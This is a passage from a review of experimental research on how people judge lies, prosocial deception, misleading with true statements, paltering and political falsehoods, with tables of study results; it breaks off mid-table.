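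The computer's interference also separates telling a lie from causing a false belief. The Receiver got a false message in four of the eight groups. In two of these the Sender's lie got through, and in the other two the computer replaced an honest message. Comparing these four groups with the other four is the same as testing for a three-way interaction between lying, intention and outcome, and Levine and Schweitzer found no interaction involving outcome. Participants apparently penalised the decision to lie, whether or not a falsehood reached the Receiver. This suggests that truthfulness mattered more to them than truth value, at least when a machine caused the two to differ.

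### Outcome bias

Outcome bias is the tendency to judge the same act more harshly when it turns out badly. Nobes et al. (2023) describe a story about a man called Garmess, whom people judge leniently or severely depending on whether his victim turns out to be a dangerous intruder, even though his intentions and actions are the same in both versions. According to *Evidence for arrogance*, Gino and colleagues found that the results of unethical behaviour influence people's judgements of how ethical it was.

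The Number Game is a well-designed test of whether this happens with lies, because only chance separates the good outcomes from the bad ones and participants know what the Sender was trying to do. About a quarter of participants failed at least one of three questions about what had happened in the game, but excluding them didn't change the findings. Judging from the published statistics, the margin of error on the outcome effect was about a third of a point, so the experiment could have missed a small outcome bias, but not one as large as the penalty for lying.

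Two features of the experiment may explain why no bias appeared. First, participants rated the Sender's character, and Cushman's welding stories suggest that outcomes affect blame and punishment much more than judgements of wrongness. Second, the instructions told participants that the computer would interfere 25% of the time. People who know how something turned out tend to think it was likely all along, and *Evidence for arrogance* notes that they do this even when researchers tell them to ignore the outcome. A person whose lie ends badly can then look reckless, but this is less likely when participants have been told the odds.

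The harm was also tiny. *Which Matters More* (2025) reports that severe outcomes can weaken the influence of intentions on blame, but only from some of the perspectives participants took. Outcome bias may therefore affect judgements of a doctor whose well-meant lie leads to a fatal allergic reaction, but not judgements of a Sender who costs someone a dollar.

Whether it would be a mistake for observers to let the outcome affect their judgement depends on one's moral theory. *Moral judgment as information processing* points out that the word "bias" implies that observers should consider only what was in the person's mind, whereas a strict consequentialist would want them to take the outcome into account.

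### Who gains and who pays

In the third experiment, telling the truth always earned the Sender $2 and the Receiver nothing. Levine and Schweitzer varied only the consequences of lying. The 269 participants, recruited online, rated a Sender who had either lied or told the truth.

| Effect of lying instead of telling the truth | Moral character after truth | Moral character after lie | Difference |
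|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.52 | 3.58 | −0.94 |
| Sender loses 25 cents | 4.75 | 3.68 | −1.07 |
| Receiver gains $1 | 3.87 | 5.03 | +1.16 |
| Receiver gains $1, Sender loses 25 cents | 3.93 | 4.75 | +0.82 |

The first row isolates honesty better than anything in the trolley experiments. Nobody's pay depends on the lie, yet lying lowers the Sender's rating by nearly a point, about the same as in the second experiment. Part of this penalty may reflect suspicion that someone who lies for no reason might lie about anything. But the penalty is hard to explain if observers care only about who gets the money.

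Averaged over the whole table, lying had no significant effect on ratings of moral character (p = 0.887), because the lower ratings for lying in the first two rows cancelled out the higher ratings in the last two.

Honest Senders said the same thing and produced the same payoffs in all four versions, but observers rated them about 0.6 points lower when a lie would have helped the Receiver than when it would have changed nothing. Observers seem to judge a true statement partly by what the speaker could have achieved by lying.

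The consequences for the Receiver changed observers' moral judgements in the third experiment, although the outcome had not changed them in the second. These results are compatible because a Sender in the third experiment could foresee the lie's probable effect, and observers could treat that as evidence of the Sender's intentions.

Consequences for the Sender made no difference, but lying cost the Sender only 25 cents, so observers might still give a liar credit for a larger sacrifice. The experiment also did not include lies that benefited the liar. Levine and Schweitzer list lies with mixed motives as a question for future research.

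Ratings of a person's honesty also reflect more than how observers view the statement itself. In the second experiment, participants gave altruistic liars an average of 3.91 for honesty and selfish liars 2.42, although both had knowingly reported the wrong number. *I Like the Food You Made!* cites similar findings that children and adults see a prosocial lie as less of a lie.

### When the truth does unnecessary harm

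The benefit of a lie in the Number Game is a dollar. Emma Levine's *Community standards of deception* (2022) examines lies with less tangible benefits. Levine proposes that people accept a lie when it prevents unnecessary harm. She considers harm unnecessary when the truth would cause pain without helping the person learn, improve or change what happens.

In one experiment, she varied how much the truth would hurt and how useful it would be in the long run. The percentages below show how many observers thought lying was more ethical than telling the truth. They come from figures that Jensen and colleagues quote.

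| | Truth has little lasting value | Truth has lasting value |
|---|---|---|
| Truth hurts now | 67% | 11% |
| Truth does not hurt now | 19% | 6% |

The prospect of pain raised support for lying by 48 percentage points when the truth was of little use, but by only 5 points when the truth was useful. Most people therefore don't think sparing someone's feelings is enough to justify a lie.

Chicago Booth, where Levine works, describes another of her experiments, in which a manager has a list of employees to lay off within a month. One of them drops in on a Friday afternoon to ask about the reorganisation. Just under 23% of participants said the manager could lie. The figure was 52% when the employee was getting married the next day, so that a lie would delay the truth until after the wedding.

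The research identified eight "community standards", or situations in which most participants found it ethical to lie:

- The person is emotionally fragile.
- The person is close to death.
- The truth would confuse the person.
- The lie saves the person from embarrassment in public.
- The lie lets the person concentrate on something important.
- The matter is subjective.
- The matter is trivial.
- The person can no longer do anything about the situation.

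Participants gave similar answers whether they imagined themselves as the liar, the person hearing the lie or a bystander. One wrote that if a negligent driver killed their dog, they would rather hear that it had died peacefully in its sleep. Another wanted friends to be honest about an outfit while they were still at home and had time to change, but not once they were out.

This agreement does not hold when the benefit is debatable. According to Chicago Booth's *When lying helps, and when it hurts*, Levine, Lupoli and Greenberg found that well-meant lies can cause strong resentment unless they clearly benefit the listener. Speakers are also poor judges of when a lie is necessary. *Harnessing the benefits of honesty* (Le and Chopik, 2025) reviews studies in which people overestimated how much the truth would hurt others. A person could therefore sincerely follow the unnecessary-harm standard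 and still tell many lies the listener would not have wanted.

### Honesty without checking the consequences

Jensen and colleagues propose that people who approve of some lies still say honesty is the best policy because they care more about preventing harmful lies than about allowing helpful ones. They compare unconditional honesty (telling the truth without finding out whether it will hurt) with "looking" (checking the consequences before deciding whether to tell the truth).

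In their first experiment, a colleague in an ill-fitting suit asks how he looks before an important presentation. When participants knew he couldn't change suits, 55% thought it was most ethical to lie, but 78% favoured the truth when they knew he could. Whether he could change mattered to the 44% who gave different answers in the two cases. But in a separate group that didn't know whether he could, only 29% said it was most ethical to find out before answering, while 58% said to tell the truth straight away and 13% to lie.

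The researchers then used a coin-flip game to study the speaker's reputation. The speaker reports heads or tails, and one report earns a partner $1 while the other costs the partner $1. The speaker doesn't know which report helps the partner, but can find out before answering. The truth is as likely to hurt the partner as to help, so looking has an obvious benefit. Even so, the 240 participants gave speakers who told the truth without looking an average of 4.37 for morality, against 4.06 for speakers who looked. They also trusted the advice of speakers who hadn't looked more. When guessing how much money was in a jar, participants moved their guesses 68% of the way towards the advice of a speaker who had told the truth without looking, and 52% of the way towards that of one who had looked.

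Participants in the next experiment estimated a 25% chance that a speaker who looked would tell a harmful lie, but only 1 of 78 speakers did so after learning that the truth would help their partner. Among the 76 who learned that the truth would hurt, 34 told a helpful lie, close to what participants had predicted. Observers were therefore punishing people for looking partly because they greatly overestimated the risk of a harmful lie.

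Another experiment, with 770 participants, removed the risk. In one condition, speakers who looked had already committed to giving whichever report would earn their partner money, so they would lie if the truth was harmful and be honest if it was helpful. Without this commitment, speakers who looked scored 4.69 for morality, compared with 5.41 for unconditionally honest speakers. With it, both scored 5.34. More people failed the comprehension questions in the commitment condition, so the groups may not be perfectly comparable. However, Jensen and colleagues found the same pattern when they combined 13 of their studies. Unconditional honesty had an advantage of about half a standard deviation when looking could lead to harm, and no reliable advantage when it couldn't.

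These results suggest that many people support a strict honesty norm for its consequences, because it rules out the lies they consider worst. But they may also value honesty for other reasons. Participants thought that unconditionally honest speakers held honesty as a personal value more than speakers who looked did. This belief helped explain the higher moral ratings, even when the commitment had ruled out harmful lies.

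In two supplementary studies, participants learned the outcome before giving their ratings. They rated unconditional honesty above looking at the consequences first when both had led to harm, but not when both had led to a good result. Participants could have been reacting to the speaker's intentions rather than showing outcome bias, because a speaker who looks at the consequences and then causes harm does so knowingly.

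### Admiring the liar, choosing the honest critic

In *Selective (dis)honesty*, Cantarero and Białek (2025) asked people to judge four critics, each of whom speaks in private to two cooks, Kate and Amy. Each cook has made a bad dish, but Kate takes criticism well and Amy takes it badly. In the first study, 296 participants rated all four critics from 1 to 7. In the second, participants chose between them.

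| Critic | Tells Kate | Tells Amy | Moral character | Trustworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prosocial liar | Lie | Lie | 5.21 | 3.70 |
| Sensitive | Truth | Lie | 5.06 | 4.19 |
| Honest | Truth | Truth | 4.77 | 5.53 |
| Insensitive | Lie | Truth | 3.73 | 3.38 |

The prosocial liar scored 0.44 points higher than the honest critic on moral character but 1.83 points lower on trustworthiness. In the second study, 584 people chose a critic for themselves, for another person or for someone who struggles with criticism.

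| Choice | For oneself | For another person | For someone who struggles with criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 59% | 64% | 52% |
| Prosocial liar | 17% | 12% | 22% |
| Sensitive | 15% | 9% | 19% |
| Insensitive | 10% | 14% | 6% |

The honest critic was the most popular choice in every case, and people's choices for themselves didn't differ significantly from their choices for an unspecified other person. Even when choosing for Amy, who struggles with criticism, 59% picked a critic who would tell her the truth. That figure includes people who chose the insensitive critic, who is honest with people like Amy.

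Part of the gap between judging and choosing may come from how the researchers measured morality. Their score averages four scales, some of which favour a gentle liar over a blunt critic, such as "merciless" to "empathetic" and "violent" to "peaceful". On the scale from "bad" to "good", the honest critic averaged 5.00 and the prosocial liar 4.91, which was not a significant difference. This doesn't undermine the Number Game results, because Levine and Schweitzer asked directly how ethical, moral and good someone was.

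The two tasks also differ in that a moral rating is a judgement of someone who has already spoken, whereas choosing a critic means deciding whose words to rely on in future. A cook learns nothing from someone who praises every dish, however kind the motive. A person can therefore admire the liar and choose the honest critic without contradiction. The choice doesn't have to express a moral objection to lying, since someone with no such objection would still want to know whether their food was any good.

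Levine says that a lie which truly benefits the other person can increase trust in the liar's goodwill, but that any lie damages trust in the liar's word. Experiments by Levine and Schweitzer (2015) support the claim about goodwill. Prosocial lies made people more willing to pass money to the liar in a trust game, where they had to rely on the liar's generosity. The critics' trustworthiness scores fit the claim about a liar's word.

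The preference for honest critics also fits the community standards. A cook can use criticism to make a better dish next time, so the truth has lasting value even if it hurts.

Cantarero and Białek acknowledge that they used a single scenario and that the choices were hypothetical. Their averages also don't show how many people rated the liar as more moral and then chose the honest critic.

### What carries over to persuasion

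Most of these lies comfort someone or give feedback rather than argue for an action. The Number Game comes closer to persuasion because the Sender's message steers the Receiver's choice, but the Sender gives no reasons and the Receiver has no existing opinion to change. Shalvi, Levine and colleagues (2025), in *The science of honesty*, also warn that most evidence on when people lie comes from isolated, low-risk settings, and these games share that weakness.

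The basic penalty for lying probably carries over to persuasion. It was close to one point on a seven-point scale, both in the laboratory and online, and it does not depend on comforting anyone. If two doctors recommend the same tablet with equally good intentions, observers should think less of the one who lies about side effects. The findings on trust apply even more directly, because the jar task measured how far people followed advice.

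The reasoning behind the community standards suggests that people would disapprove of lying to persuade. A persuader usually addresses someone who still has a decision to make, so the truth is useful. The patient deciding whether to take a tablet can act on it, like the colleague who can still change his suit. When the truth was painful but useful, only 11% of observers favoured lying.

That seems hard to reconcile with the trolley experiments, in which participants judged the lies favourably more than half the time. One explanation is that the trolley lie benefits five workers, while the lies in Levine's research mostly benefit the person who hears them. Researchers could test this by adding a third player to the Number Game, who earns the dollar when the Receiver believes a lie. If observers are as forgiving as before, the total benefit excuses the lie, rather than the benefit to the person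 deceived. When a lie serves a political cause, observers may also disagree about whether the cause is good.

Persuaders with something to gain also need to be tested separately. A salesperson may honestly believe that a product is good for the customer and also earn a commission on it, and the experiments above don't show how observers would judge such a person for lying. *I'm Just Being Honest* (Levine and Munguia Gomez, 2020) offers some evidence about telling the truth. In its experiments with advice and economic games, people were more likely to behave selfishly, and to justify it, when the selfish option was also the honest one. A true sales pitch may therefore be judged more leniently than its motive deserves.

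## True statements that mislead, honest mistakes and bad arguments

In the Number Game, observers seemed to penalise the decision to lie, whether or not a falsehood reached the other player. The doctor's claim that none of her patients has reported a side effect can separate truth from intention more clearly. The claim is true but misleading if only two patients have taken the tablet, and false but sincere if a nurse forgot to pass on a complaint. The doctor can also believe everything she says and still give the patient a bad reason to take the tablet.

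An observer who cares about literal truth should judge the misleading doctor less harshly than a liar, and the mistaken doctor more harshly than one who is right, whereas someone who cares only about the intent to deceive should make neither distinction.

### Is lying worse than misleading?

Cohen and Zultan (2021), in *The Deceiving Game*, call the two main philosophical positions the classical view and the equivalence thesis. The classical view, which Augustine, Aquinas and Kant held, is that lying is morally worse than other ways of deceiving someone. The equivalence thesis is that the form of the deception makes no moral difference. Cohen and Zultan think the classical view still dominates, but Herzog (2020), in *Lying, Misleading, and the Argument from Cultural Slopes*, says many philosophers have rejected the distinction.

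Defenders of the classical view argue that lying is more disrespectful than misleading, that people have a right to the truth only about what a speaker asserts, and that a liar loses more credibility. The credibility argument is probably the best, because it identifies something the listener loses. Suppose a patient knows that his doctor sometimes misleads people but never lies. He can protect himself by asking how many patients have taken the tablet, and she must either tell him or visibly avoid the question. If she were willing to lie, no question would protect him. But asking only helps a patient who suspects something and knows what to ask.

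The best argument for the equivalence thesis is that lying and misleading with a true statement share the features that seem to make deception wrong. The speaker intends to create a false belief, and the listener ends up with one. *Lying, Deceptive Implicatures, and Commitment* (Wiegmann, Willemsen and Meibauer, 2022) describes an example from the philosopher Jennifer Saul. A dying woman asks her doctor whether her son is well. The doctor saw him yesterday, when he was fine, but knows that he has since died in an accident. The doctor could lie and say "He is fine", or could say truthfully "I saw your son yesterday and he was fine." Comforting her with a false belief may be wrong or it may be kind, but the choice between these two sentences hardly seems to change that.

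Some philosophers reply that a misled listener draws the false conclusion herself and so shares the responsibility. According to Herzog, Saul rejects this because the same reasoning fails in other cases, such as burglary, where the burglar is no less guilty if someone left a window open. Saul suggests that people who think misleading is better than lying confuse judging the speaker's character with judging the act.

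Herzog bases her own argument for a moral difference between lying and misleading on how they affect other people. In her example, a team leader has already chosen someone for a job that is officially still open, and an employee asks about it on behalf of a friend. The team leader could lie by saying that she hasn't decided yet, or mislead him by saying "I'm sure we'll find a good person." People in organisations copy what they see their colleagues do and rarely have time to discuss the reasons. A visible lie can therefore signal that lying is acceptable, and each person who follows the example makes the next lie easier. "Do not lie" is a simple rule that people can converge on, so Herzog thinks it is often better to mislead than to weaken that rule by lying.

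This is a good reason to protect the rule, but it doesn't make a lie worse for the person who hears it. It is also a weak reason when nobody else will find out about the lie, or when the group has no rule against protective lies. Misleading can spread by imitation too. But the rule against lying is easier to apply, because anyone can compare a speaker's words with the facts, whereas judging whether a speaker misled someone depends on what the speaker wanted the listener to infer.

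### How observers judge matched cases

In *Is lying morally different from misleading?*, Wiegmann and Engelmann tested the two positions against the judgements of 761 ordinary people, using ten matched pairs of cases. In one pair, Dennis is going to a party and wants to keep his annoying friend Rebecca away. She probably won't go unless she thinks he is going. When she asks, he either lies that he isn't going or says "I have to work," which is true because he has a long day of work before the party.

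Participants judged lying and misleading with a true statement to be morally about the same. They also expected the two to have about the same effect on future trust, and drew similar conclusions about the speaker's character. Some comparisons showed the two versions side by side, so participants who thought the wording mattered could easily have said so.

Yet when the researchers asked participants how they would deceive someone if they had to, a clear majority preferred to mislead rather than lie. This doesn't contradict their moral judgements, because the choice shows which option people prefer but not by how much. Someone who thinks lying is only slightly worse will still choose to mislead, and so will someone who sees no moral difference but wants to be able to deny the deception later.

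### When people call a true statement a lie

Observers may judge misleading and lying alike because they think misleading someone is lying. Philosophers usually separate the two by distinguishing what a speaker says from what the speaker implies. Paul Grice called one kind of implied meaning a conversational implicature. For example, Rebecca assumes Dennis is answering her question, so she takes "I have to work" to mean that he can't come.

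Wiegmann and Willemsen (2017), in *How the truth can make a great lie*, tested whether people think it is lying to imply something false. In one story, Jane has had coffee with Steven, her ex-fiancé and colleague. When her jealous partner asks whether she saw Steven that day, she replies, "Steven has been sick the whole week," which is true, although Steven came to work anyway. Of the participants who read this story, 81% agreed that she had lied. In another story, 76% said the same of a car salesman who gave a similar kind of answer.

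Fewer people accused the speaker of lying in other versions. When Jane described her lunch break but left out the meeting, 65% said she had lied. When she changed the subject, 30% did. The figures for the salesman were 69% and 56%.

Wiegmann and colleagues later gave 400 participants fourteen stories with deceptive implicatures, and participants judged ten of them to be lies. Participants were more likely to call an implicature a lie when they thought the speaker had committed to the implied claim. However, in earlier work that Wiegmann and colleagues review, 20 participants rated eleven of fifteen implicatures as closer to "not a lie". The results probably depend on which stories researchers choose and how easily each one can be interpreted innocently.

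These results don't settle why people disapprove so much of misleading. People may condemn Jane because they think she lied, or they may say she lied because they want to condemn her. Wiegmann and Willemsen raise the second possibility, since participants in most of their experiments had no other way to criticise the speaker.

### The Deceiving Game

Cohen and Zultan studied what people do when they can earn money by deceiving someone. In their game, an investor has 100 points and decides how many to put into a project. A consultant advises the investor and earns one point for every point invested, whether or not the project succeeds.

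The game works as follows:

1. A computer randomly picks one of two urns. The blue urn contains three blue balls and two orange ones, and the orange urn contains three orange balls and two blue ones.
2. The project succeeds only if the computer picked the blue urn. The investor then receives a return of 250%, but otherwise loses the whole investment.
3. The consultant sees three balls from the urn. These always include one of each colour, so the third ball decides which colour is in the majority.
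4. The consultant sends one of two messages, and the investor decides how much to invest.

The chance that the computer picked the blue urn is two thirds if most of the balls are blue and one third if most are orange. If a successful project pays back 2.5 points for each point invested, the investor can expect 2.5 × 2/3 ≈ 1.67 points per point invested after a blue majority, but only 2.5 × 1/3 ≈ 0.83 after an orange one. A consultant who sees an orange majority therefore has a reason to hide it, because an investor who knows about it should expect to lose money by investing.

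Cohen and Zultan randomly assigned 139 economics students to three conditions, each with its own way of deceiving the investor. The table shows how many students deceived the investor after seeing an orange majority. The last column shows how much more investors put in after the favourable message than after the unfavourable one.

| Condition | Favourable message | Deceived the investor | Extra investment |
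|---|---|---|---|
| Lying | "I saw two blue balls" | 31 of 48 (64.6%) | 30.5 points |
| False implication | "I saw blue" | 24 of 47 (51.1%) | 39.3 points |
| Nonverbal deception | Betting five points on the blue urn | 25 of 44 (56.8%) | 30.7 points |

The statement "I saw blue" is always true, but it suggests a blue majority. The bet conveys the same thing without words, because the investor sees whether the consultant placed it.

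Cohen and Zultan reasoned that if the arguments for the classical view were right about how people behave, consultants would be less willing to lie than to deceive in other ways, and investors would trust explicit statements more. Neither happened. Lying was the most common form of deception, although the differences were not statistically significant. The deception rate was 10.7 percentage points higher for lying than for the other two conditions combined, with a margin of error from about 6 points lower to 28 points higher.

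The second experiment had 168 participants in a laboratory, bringing the total to 307. Each person played ten rounds in each role and saw the result after every round. Consultants lied and falsely implied at almost the same rate, and investors trusted both kinds of message equally. Nonverbal deception was somewhat less common, but again the difference was not significant. One possible reason is that it meant losing points on average, since a five-point bet returns only 3.3 points on average after an orange majority.

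People's choices in this game don't directly measure their moral judgements. A student can think that lying is worse than misleading and still lie for the money. Consultants may also have expected "I saw two blue balls" to be more convincing than "I saw blue", so a stronger temptation to lie could have cancelled out a stronger moral objection to lying. The instructions never mentioned deception, so some students may have treated the task like bluffing at cards. Because "I saw blue" and "I saw orange" were both always true, a student could also treat them as a code for the majority colour, which would make misleading feel much like lying.

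The trust results are more useful. Investors did not rely more on the explicit message, which is evidence against the idea that lying damages credibility more because listeners rely more on what speakers assert.

### Paltering in negotiation

In *Artful Paltering*, Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2016) found that people clearly preferred paltering, or misleading with the truth, to lying. They asked 550 people to imagine selling a used car that had twice failed to start in the past year. A buyer emailed to ask whether the car had ever had problems. Half could tell the truth or lie and say it never had. The other half could tell the truth or palter by replying that the car drove smoothly and had started with no problems in very cold weather the week before.

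A successful sale earned a $1 bonus. The chance of a sale was 30% for the truth, 60% for the palter and 80% for the lie. Lying was most likely to earn the bonus, but only 55% of those who could lie did so, compared with 71% of those who could palter. Participants rated the palter 4.05 out of 7 on an index of honesty and ethics, and the lie 2.12.

This seems to conflict with the Deceiving Game, in which people lied at least as often as they misled. One difference is that the statement about the car contains some useful information. A seller can feel he has told the buyer something worth knowing, which is harder to feel about "I saw blue".

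People on the receiving end were less forgiving. In another experiment, 155 participants imagined selling land to a company that mostly invested in housing. The land would be worth much more for commercial use. They asked the buyer whether he planned to build homes, and he gave one of three answers. They later discovered that he had known the land would soon be available for commercial development. All ratings are from 1 to 7.

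| Buyer's answer | How unethical the answer was | How unethical the buyer was | Trust in the buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest: he plans commercial development | 3.24 | 3.58 | 3.54 |
| Palter: he has only ever developed housing before | 4.30 | 4.49 | 2.54 |
| Lie: he plans to build homes | 4.61 | 4.45 | 2.18 |

The differences between the palter and the lie were not significant, but with about 50 people in each group, people could in fact judge the lie almost a full point more unethical than the palter. Rogers and colleagues found a similar pattern when 80 students negotiated face to face with trained actors. After learning the truth, the students rated the palterer's honesty at 2.98 and the liar's at 2.32, compared with 5.99 for the honest buyer. People may therefore judge deceivers slightly less harshly for telling the literal truth, but still much more harshly than they judge honest people.

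Rogers and colleagues also asked people to judge the same palter from either side. People who imagined misleading a buyer while selling a car rated themselves 3.42 out of 7 for honesty and trustworthiness, while those who imagined being the buyer rated the seller 2.49. The researchers attribute the gap to palterers focusing on the truth of their words and the people they deceive focusing on the false impression. The wording probably contributed too, because the researchers told buyers explicitly that the seller had knowingly withheld the facts and created the opposite impression, but told sellers only that the buyer had left without knowing about the problems.

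In a final experiment, 255 participants judged a palter more unethical when the seller used it to answer a direct question than when the seller volunteered it. The seller's words can be equally true in both cases, but a buyer who asks has shown that they care about the answer.

In a survey of 184 executives on a negotiation course, 52% said they paltered in at least some of their negotiations, and 21% said they lied. About a third thought they were being honest when they paltered, compared with 5% when they lied. There is more reason for caution about this survey than about the experiments, because of the involvement of Francesca Gino, one of the paper's authors. The blog Data Colada has presented evidence of data tampering in four other papers she co-authored, all since retracted. Gino sued the bloggers. In Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, a record of who collected the paltering paper's data,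 three of her co-authors say she was involved in data collection only for the survey of executives, and the fourth says he does not know. This does not show that anything is wrong with the survey, and the paper's main findings on moral judgement do not depend on it.

### Honest mistakes and accidental truths

Researchers can also test how much truth matters by using speakers who are wrong about the facts. In *The Truth about Lying*, Turri and Turri told 170 people a story in which federal agents ask Jacob where his friend Mary is. She is at the grocery store, but Jacob thinks she is at her brother's house. In one version he tries to help the agents and sends them to the brother's house, so he is sincere but wrong. In the other he tries to protect Mary and sends them to the grocery store, where they find her.

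Half the participants answered the question "Did Jacob lie?" and half "Did Jacob tell the truth?", but the wording made no difference. When Jacob made the honest mistake, only 8% said that he lied or didn't tell the truth. When he accidentally told the agents the truth about where she was, 78% did. Most participants said that Jacob told the truth when his statement was false, and denied it when his statement was true. In everyday speech, "telling the truth" can mean being sincere, so people who say they want persuaders to tell the truth may not be thinking about truth value at all.

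Turri and Turri suspected that participants were answering from Jacob's point of view, or using the word "lie" to express disapproval. In a later experiment, participants chose between "He tried to lie and actually did lie" and "He tried to lie but only thinks he lied." Only 10% said that Jacob had lied when his statement was true, compared with 90% when it was false. Turri and Turri concluded that a lie has to be false.

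Other researchers dispute this. Wiegmann and Willemsen note that an earlier study by Wiegmann, Samland and Waldmann found that ordinary people's judgements fit the traditional definition, which doesn't require falsity. Later experiments suggest that the new answer options were confusing. Most people who chose a similar option, that a woman thinks she lied "but did not actually lie", then said their answer meant that she had lied. They had apparently chosen it to show that her statement was true.

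Nobody in these experiments rated how morally wrong Jacob's statement was. Turri and Turri suggest that people disapprove of dishonesty whether or not it involves a falsehood, and recommend that public debate focus less on whether a politician "lied". The computer's interference in the Number Game is still the closest thing to a moral test, and it did not appear to affect observers' ratings.

Philosophers have also studied when it is proper to assert something, which is closer to a moral question. In *The Test of Truth* (2013), John Turri found that most people thought someone should not make a false claim, even with good evidence for it. In *The Norm of Assertion* (2018), Markus Kneer found instead that a false claim can be proper if the speaker has good reason to believe it. The disagreement may partly be about what "should" means. Someone can think the mistaken doctor should not have said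 that no patient had complained, because it wasn't true, without blaming her for saying it.

Both researchers' questions also involve the speaker's evidence, which matters for persuasion. A doctor who has checked her records and one who has never looked at them can make the same sincere mistake. An observer who criticises only the second doctor is reacting to her failure to check, since both doctors made the same false claim.

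### Bad arguments

A persuader can also reason badly from her claims to her conclusion. An argument can consist entirely of true statements and still be invalid, meaning that its premises don't guarantee its conclusion.

If the persuader knows her argument is bad, she is deceiving the patient about how well the evidence supports her advice, even if the advice is right. Observers who condemn her could be objecting to the deception rather than the bad reasoning. To test whether people care about reasoning for its own sake, researchers would need to ask about a persuader who thinks her argument is good.

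In *Moralized Rationality* (2016), Tomas Ståhl, Maarten Zaal and Linda Skitka found stable differences in how strongly people see relying on logic and evidence as a moral virtue. People who hold this view more strongly are more likely to want to punish those who form beliefs irrationally. Some observers might therefore see a bad argument as a moral failing and not just a mistake.

Corey Cusimano and Tania Lombrozo found a limit to this in *Morality justifies motivated reasoning in the folk ethics of belief* (2021). Their participants sometimes thought a person should believe something the evidence didn't support if the belief was morally good. For example, someone might owe it to a friend to believe the friend is innocent. If people apply the same standard to persuasion, they may excuse a weak argument for a good cause. But both sets of studies are about the person who holds a belief, whereas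 a persuader gives reasons to somebody else. Observers might judge persuaders more strictly, because their bad reasoning harms someone else, or more leniently, because that person can reject it.

Research on persuasive messages often measures something other than moral judgement. *Understanding the impact of persuasion techniques in climate change mis- and disinformation* (Bruns, Gaudeul and Nohlen, 2026) reports a study in which 5,121 people in five European countries each saw eight statements about climate change, half of them true and half false. Five of the eight used a persuasion technique, such as name-calling, an appeal to authority or the claim that there are only two options.

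Overall, the techniques reduced agreement, mainly with the true statements. Appeals to authority and claims that there were only two options increased agreement with false statements relative to true ones. Name-calling reduced agreement with both. Participants rated how far they agreed with each claim, and how convincing and understandable the statement was, but not whether it was wrong to make it. These ratings can differ from moral judgements, because a person can reject a false statement without thinking badly of whoever made it, or find a technique convincing and still disapprove of it. Bruns and colleagues also measured how far people approved of persuasion techniques in general, but used this to predict who would be influenced by them.

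The techniques also don't test reactions to bad logic alone, because people may object to a false claim rather than a bad inference. Suppose someone argues that we must either abandon climate targets or ruin the economy, that we must not ruin the economy, and that we must therefore abandon the targets. This argument is valid, but its first premise is false because it ignores other options.

None of these studies varies logical validity alone, but a study could do so with two almost identical arguments. For example, suppose a test is positive for everyone who has an infection and for nobody else. One doctor tells her patient, "Everyone who tests positive has the infection. You tested positive, so you have it." Another says, "Everyone who has the infection tests positive. You tested positive, so you have it." Both doctors are sincere, all their premises are true, and both patients have the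 infection. But only the first argument is valid, because the second doctor's premises don't rule out a positive result in someone without the infection.

If observers judged the second doctor's words less acceptable, they would be responding to her reasoning. If they judged both doctors' words equally acceptable, the researchers would still have to check whether the observers had noticed the flaw, because many people would probably miss it.

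## Surveys on falsehoods told for a political cause

In the Number Game, everyone could see that an altruistic lie earned the Receiver a dollar. People rarely agree so easily about the value of a political cause. One observer may think that a false claim about gun crime helps save lives, while another thinks it threatens people's rights. Researchers can therefore present the same falsehood to both and test whether people judge it less harshly when they support its cause.

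Supporters of a political cause are usually more lenient towards falsehoods told for it, but this doesn't show that truth is unimportant to them. They may believe the claim, or think that the speaker believed it. Even those who know it was a lie might think better of an ally who told the truth. To measure the effect of truth, researchers have to compare how the same supporters judge an honest speaker and a dishonest one, and many studies of political falsehoods don't include an honest speaker.

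### Lying for a moral conviction

In 2012, the American radio programme *This American Life* broadcast part of a monologue by Mike Daisey about conditions in a Chinese factory that made Apple products. The producers later discovered that he had made up several of the facts. Daisey maintained that his account was justified because it made people care about the workers.

Mueller and Skitka (2017), in *Liars, Damned Liars, and Zealots*, recreated this situation in an experiment. They call behaviour like Daisey's transgressive advocacy, advocacy that breaks a norm, such as the norm against lying, to achieve a goal. Participants read a monologue that they believed a public radio station had broadcast. It supported federal funding for Planned Parenthood, which provides reproductive health services, including abortion. The researchers then told a randomly chosen group that fact-checkers had found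 the monologue true, and told the rest that it was false. Participants rated how justified the speaker was in delivering it and judged the speaker's moral character.

The researchers also measured whether participants supported the funding and how far they saw it as a matter of moral conviction, which is a strong and absolute belief that a position is right or wrong. Two people can support the funding equally even if only one of them sees it as a moral question.

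According to *Transgressive Advocacy*, the researchers' own account in Science Trends, all groups valued honesty. Participants were more accepting of a false monologue when it served a cause they held as a moral conviction, and more critical of the speaker when they opposed the cause, whether or not the monologue was true. Both supporters and opponents of the cause therefore seem to have judged an honest speaker more favorably than a dishonest one. Neither this account nor the paper's abstract gives the size of either effect, so they don't show whether honesty or conviction mattered more.

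The university's announcement, UIC Today's *Study examines tolerance of political lies for shared views*, describes the result as leniency towards lies, which may be too narrow. The researchers predicted that strong conviction would make people more accepting of a speaker on their side regardless of the speaker's credibility, and report that the results supported this. If conviction raises the ratings of honest and dishonest allies by the same amount, supporters are being generous to anyone who argues for the cause, and may still penalise lying as much as everyone else does.

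The experiment has two other limitations. The researchers could randomly assign the fact-checkers' verdict but not people's convictions, and people who see reproductive services as a moral issue probably differ from others in many ways. Participants also learned that the monologue was false, but not that the speaker knew it was, so some of the apparent tolerance for lying could be tolerance for an honest mistake.

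### Leniency towards one's own party

In *Who Sees Which Political Falsehoods as More Acceptable and Why*, Galak and Critcher studied "flagged falsehoods", statements that a non-political authority such as a newspaper has identified as untrue. They chose these because voters rarely know for certain what a politician believes. They also asked participants what they thought the speaker believed.

In the first four experiments, 1,839 Americans saw an imitation of a newspaper's web page. The article reported that Steve Wooley, a fictional state politician, had made a false claim about immigration, the minimum wage or school vouchers. Wooley was a Democrat for some participants and a Republican for others, and his claim always supported his own party's position. Participants then answered three questions on a scale from −3 to +3:

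1. How likely is it that the statement is true?
2. How likely is it that the politician believes it?
3. Was it justifiable to make the statement?

The first two questions measure whether people think the newspaper got it wrong or Wooley made an honest mistake. Someone who accepts either excuse has little to forgive. People made both excuses more readily for their own party, so Galak and Critcher adjusted the answers to the third question to remove the influence of the first two. Two further experiments, with 746 participants, used claims about gun control and affirmative action. The table gives the adjusted ratings from people who were moderately to the left or right of neutral.

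| Experiments | Politician | Rating from his own side | Rating from the other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| First four | Republican | −0.13 | −0.94 |
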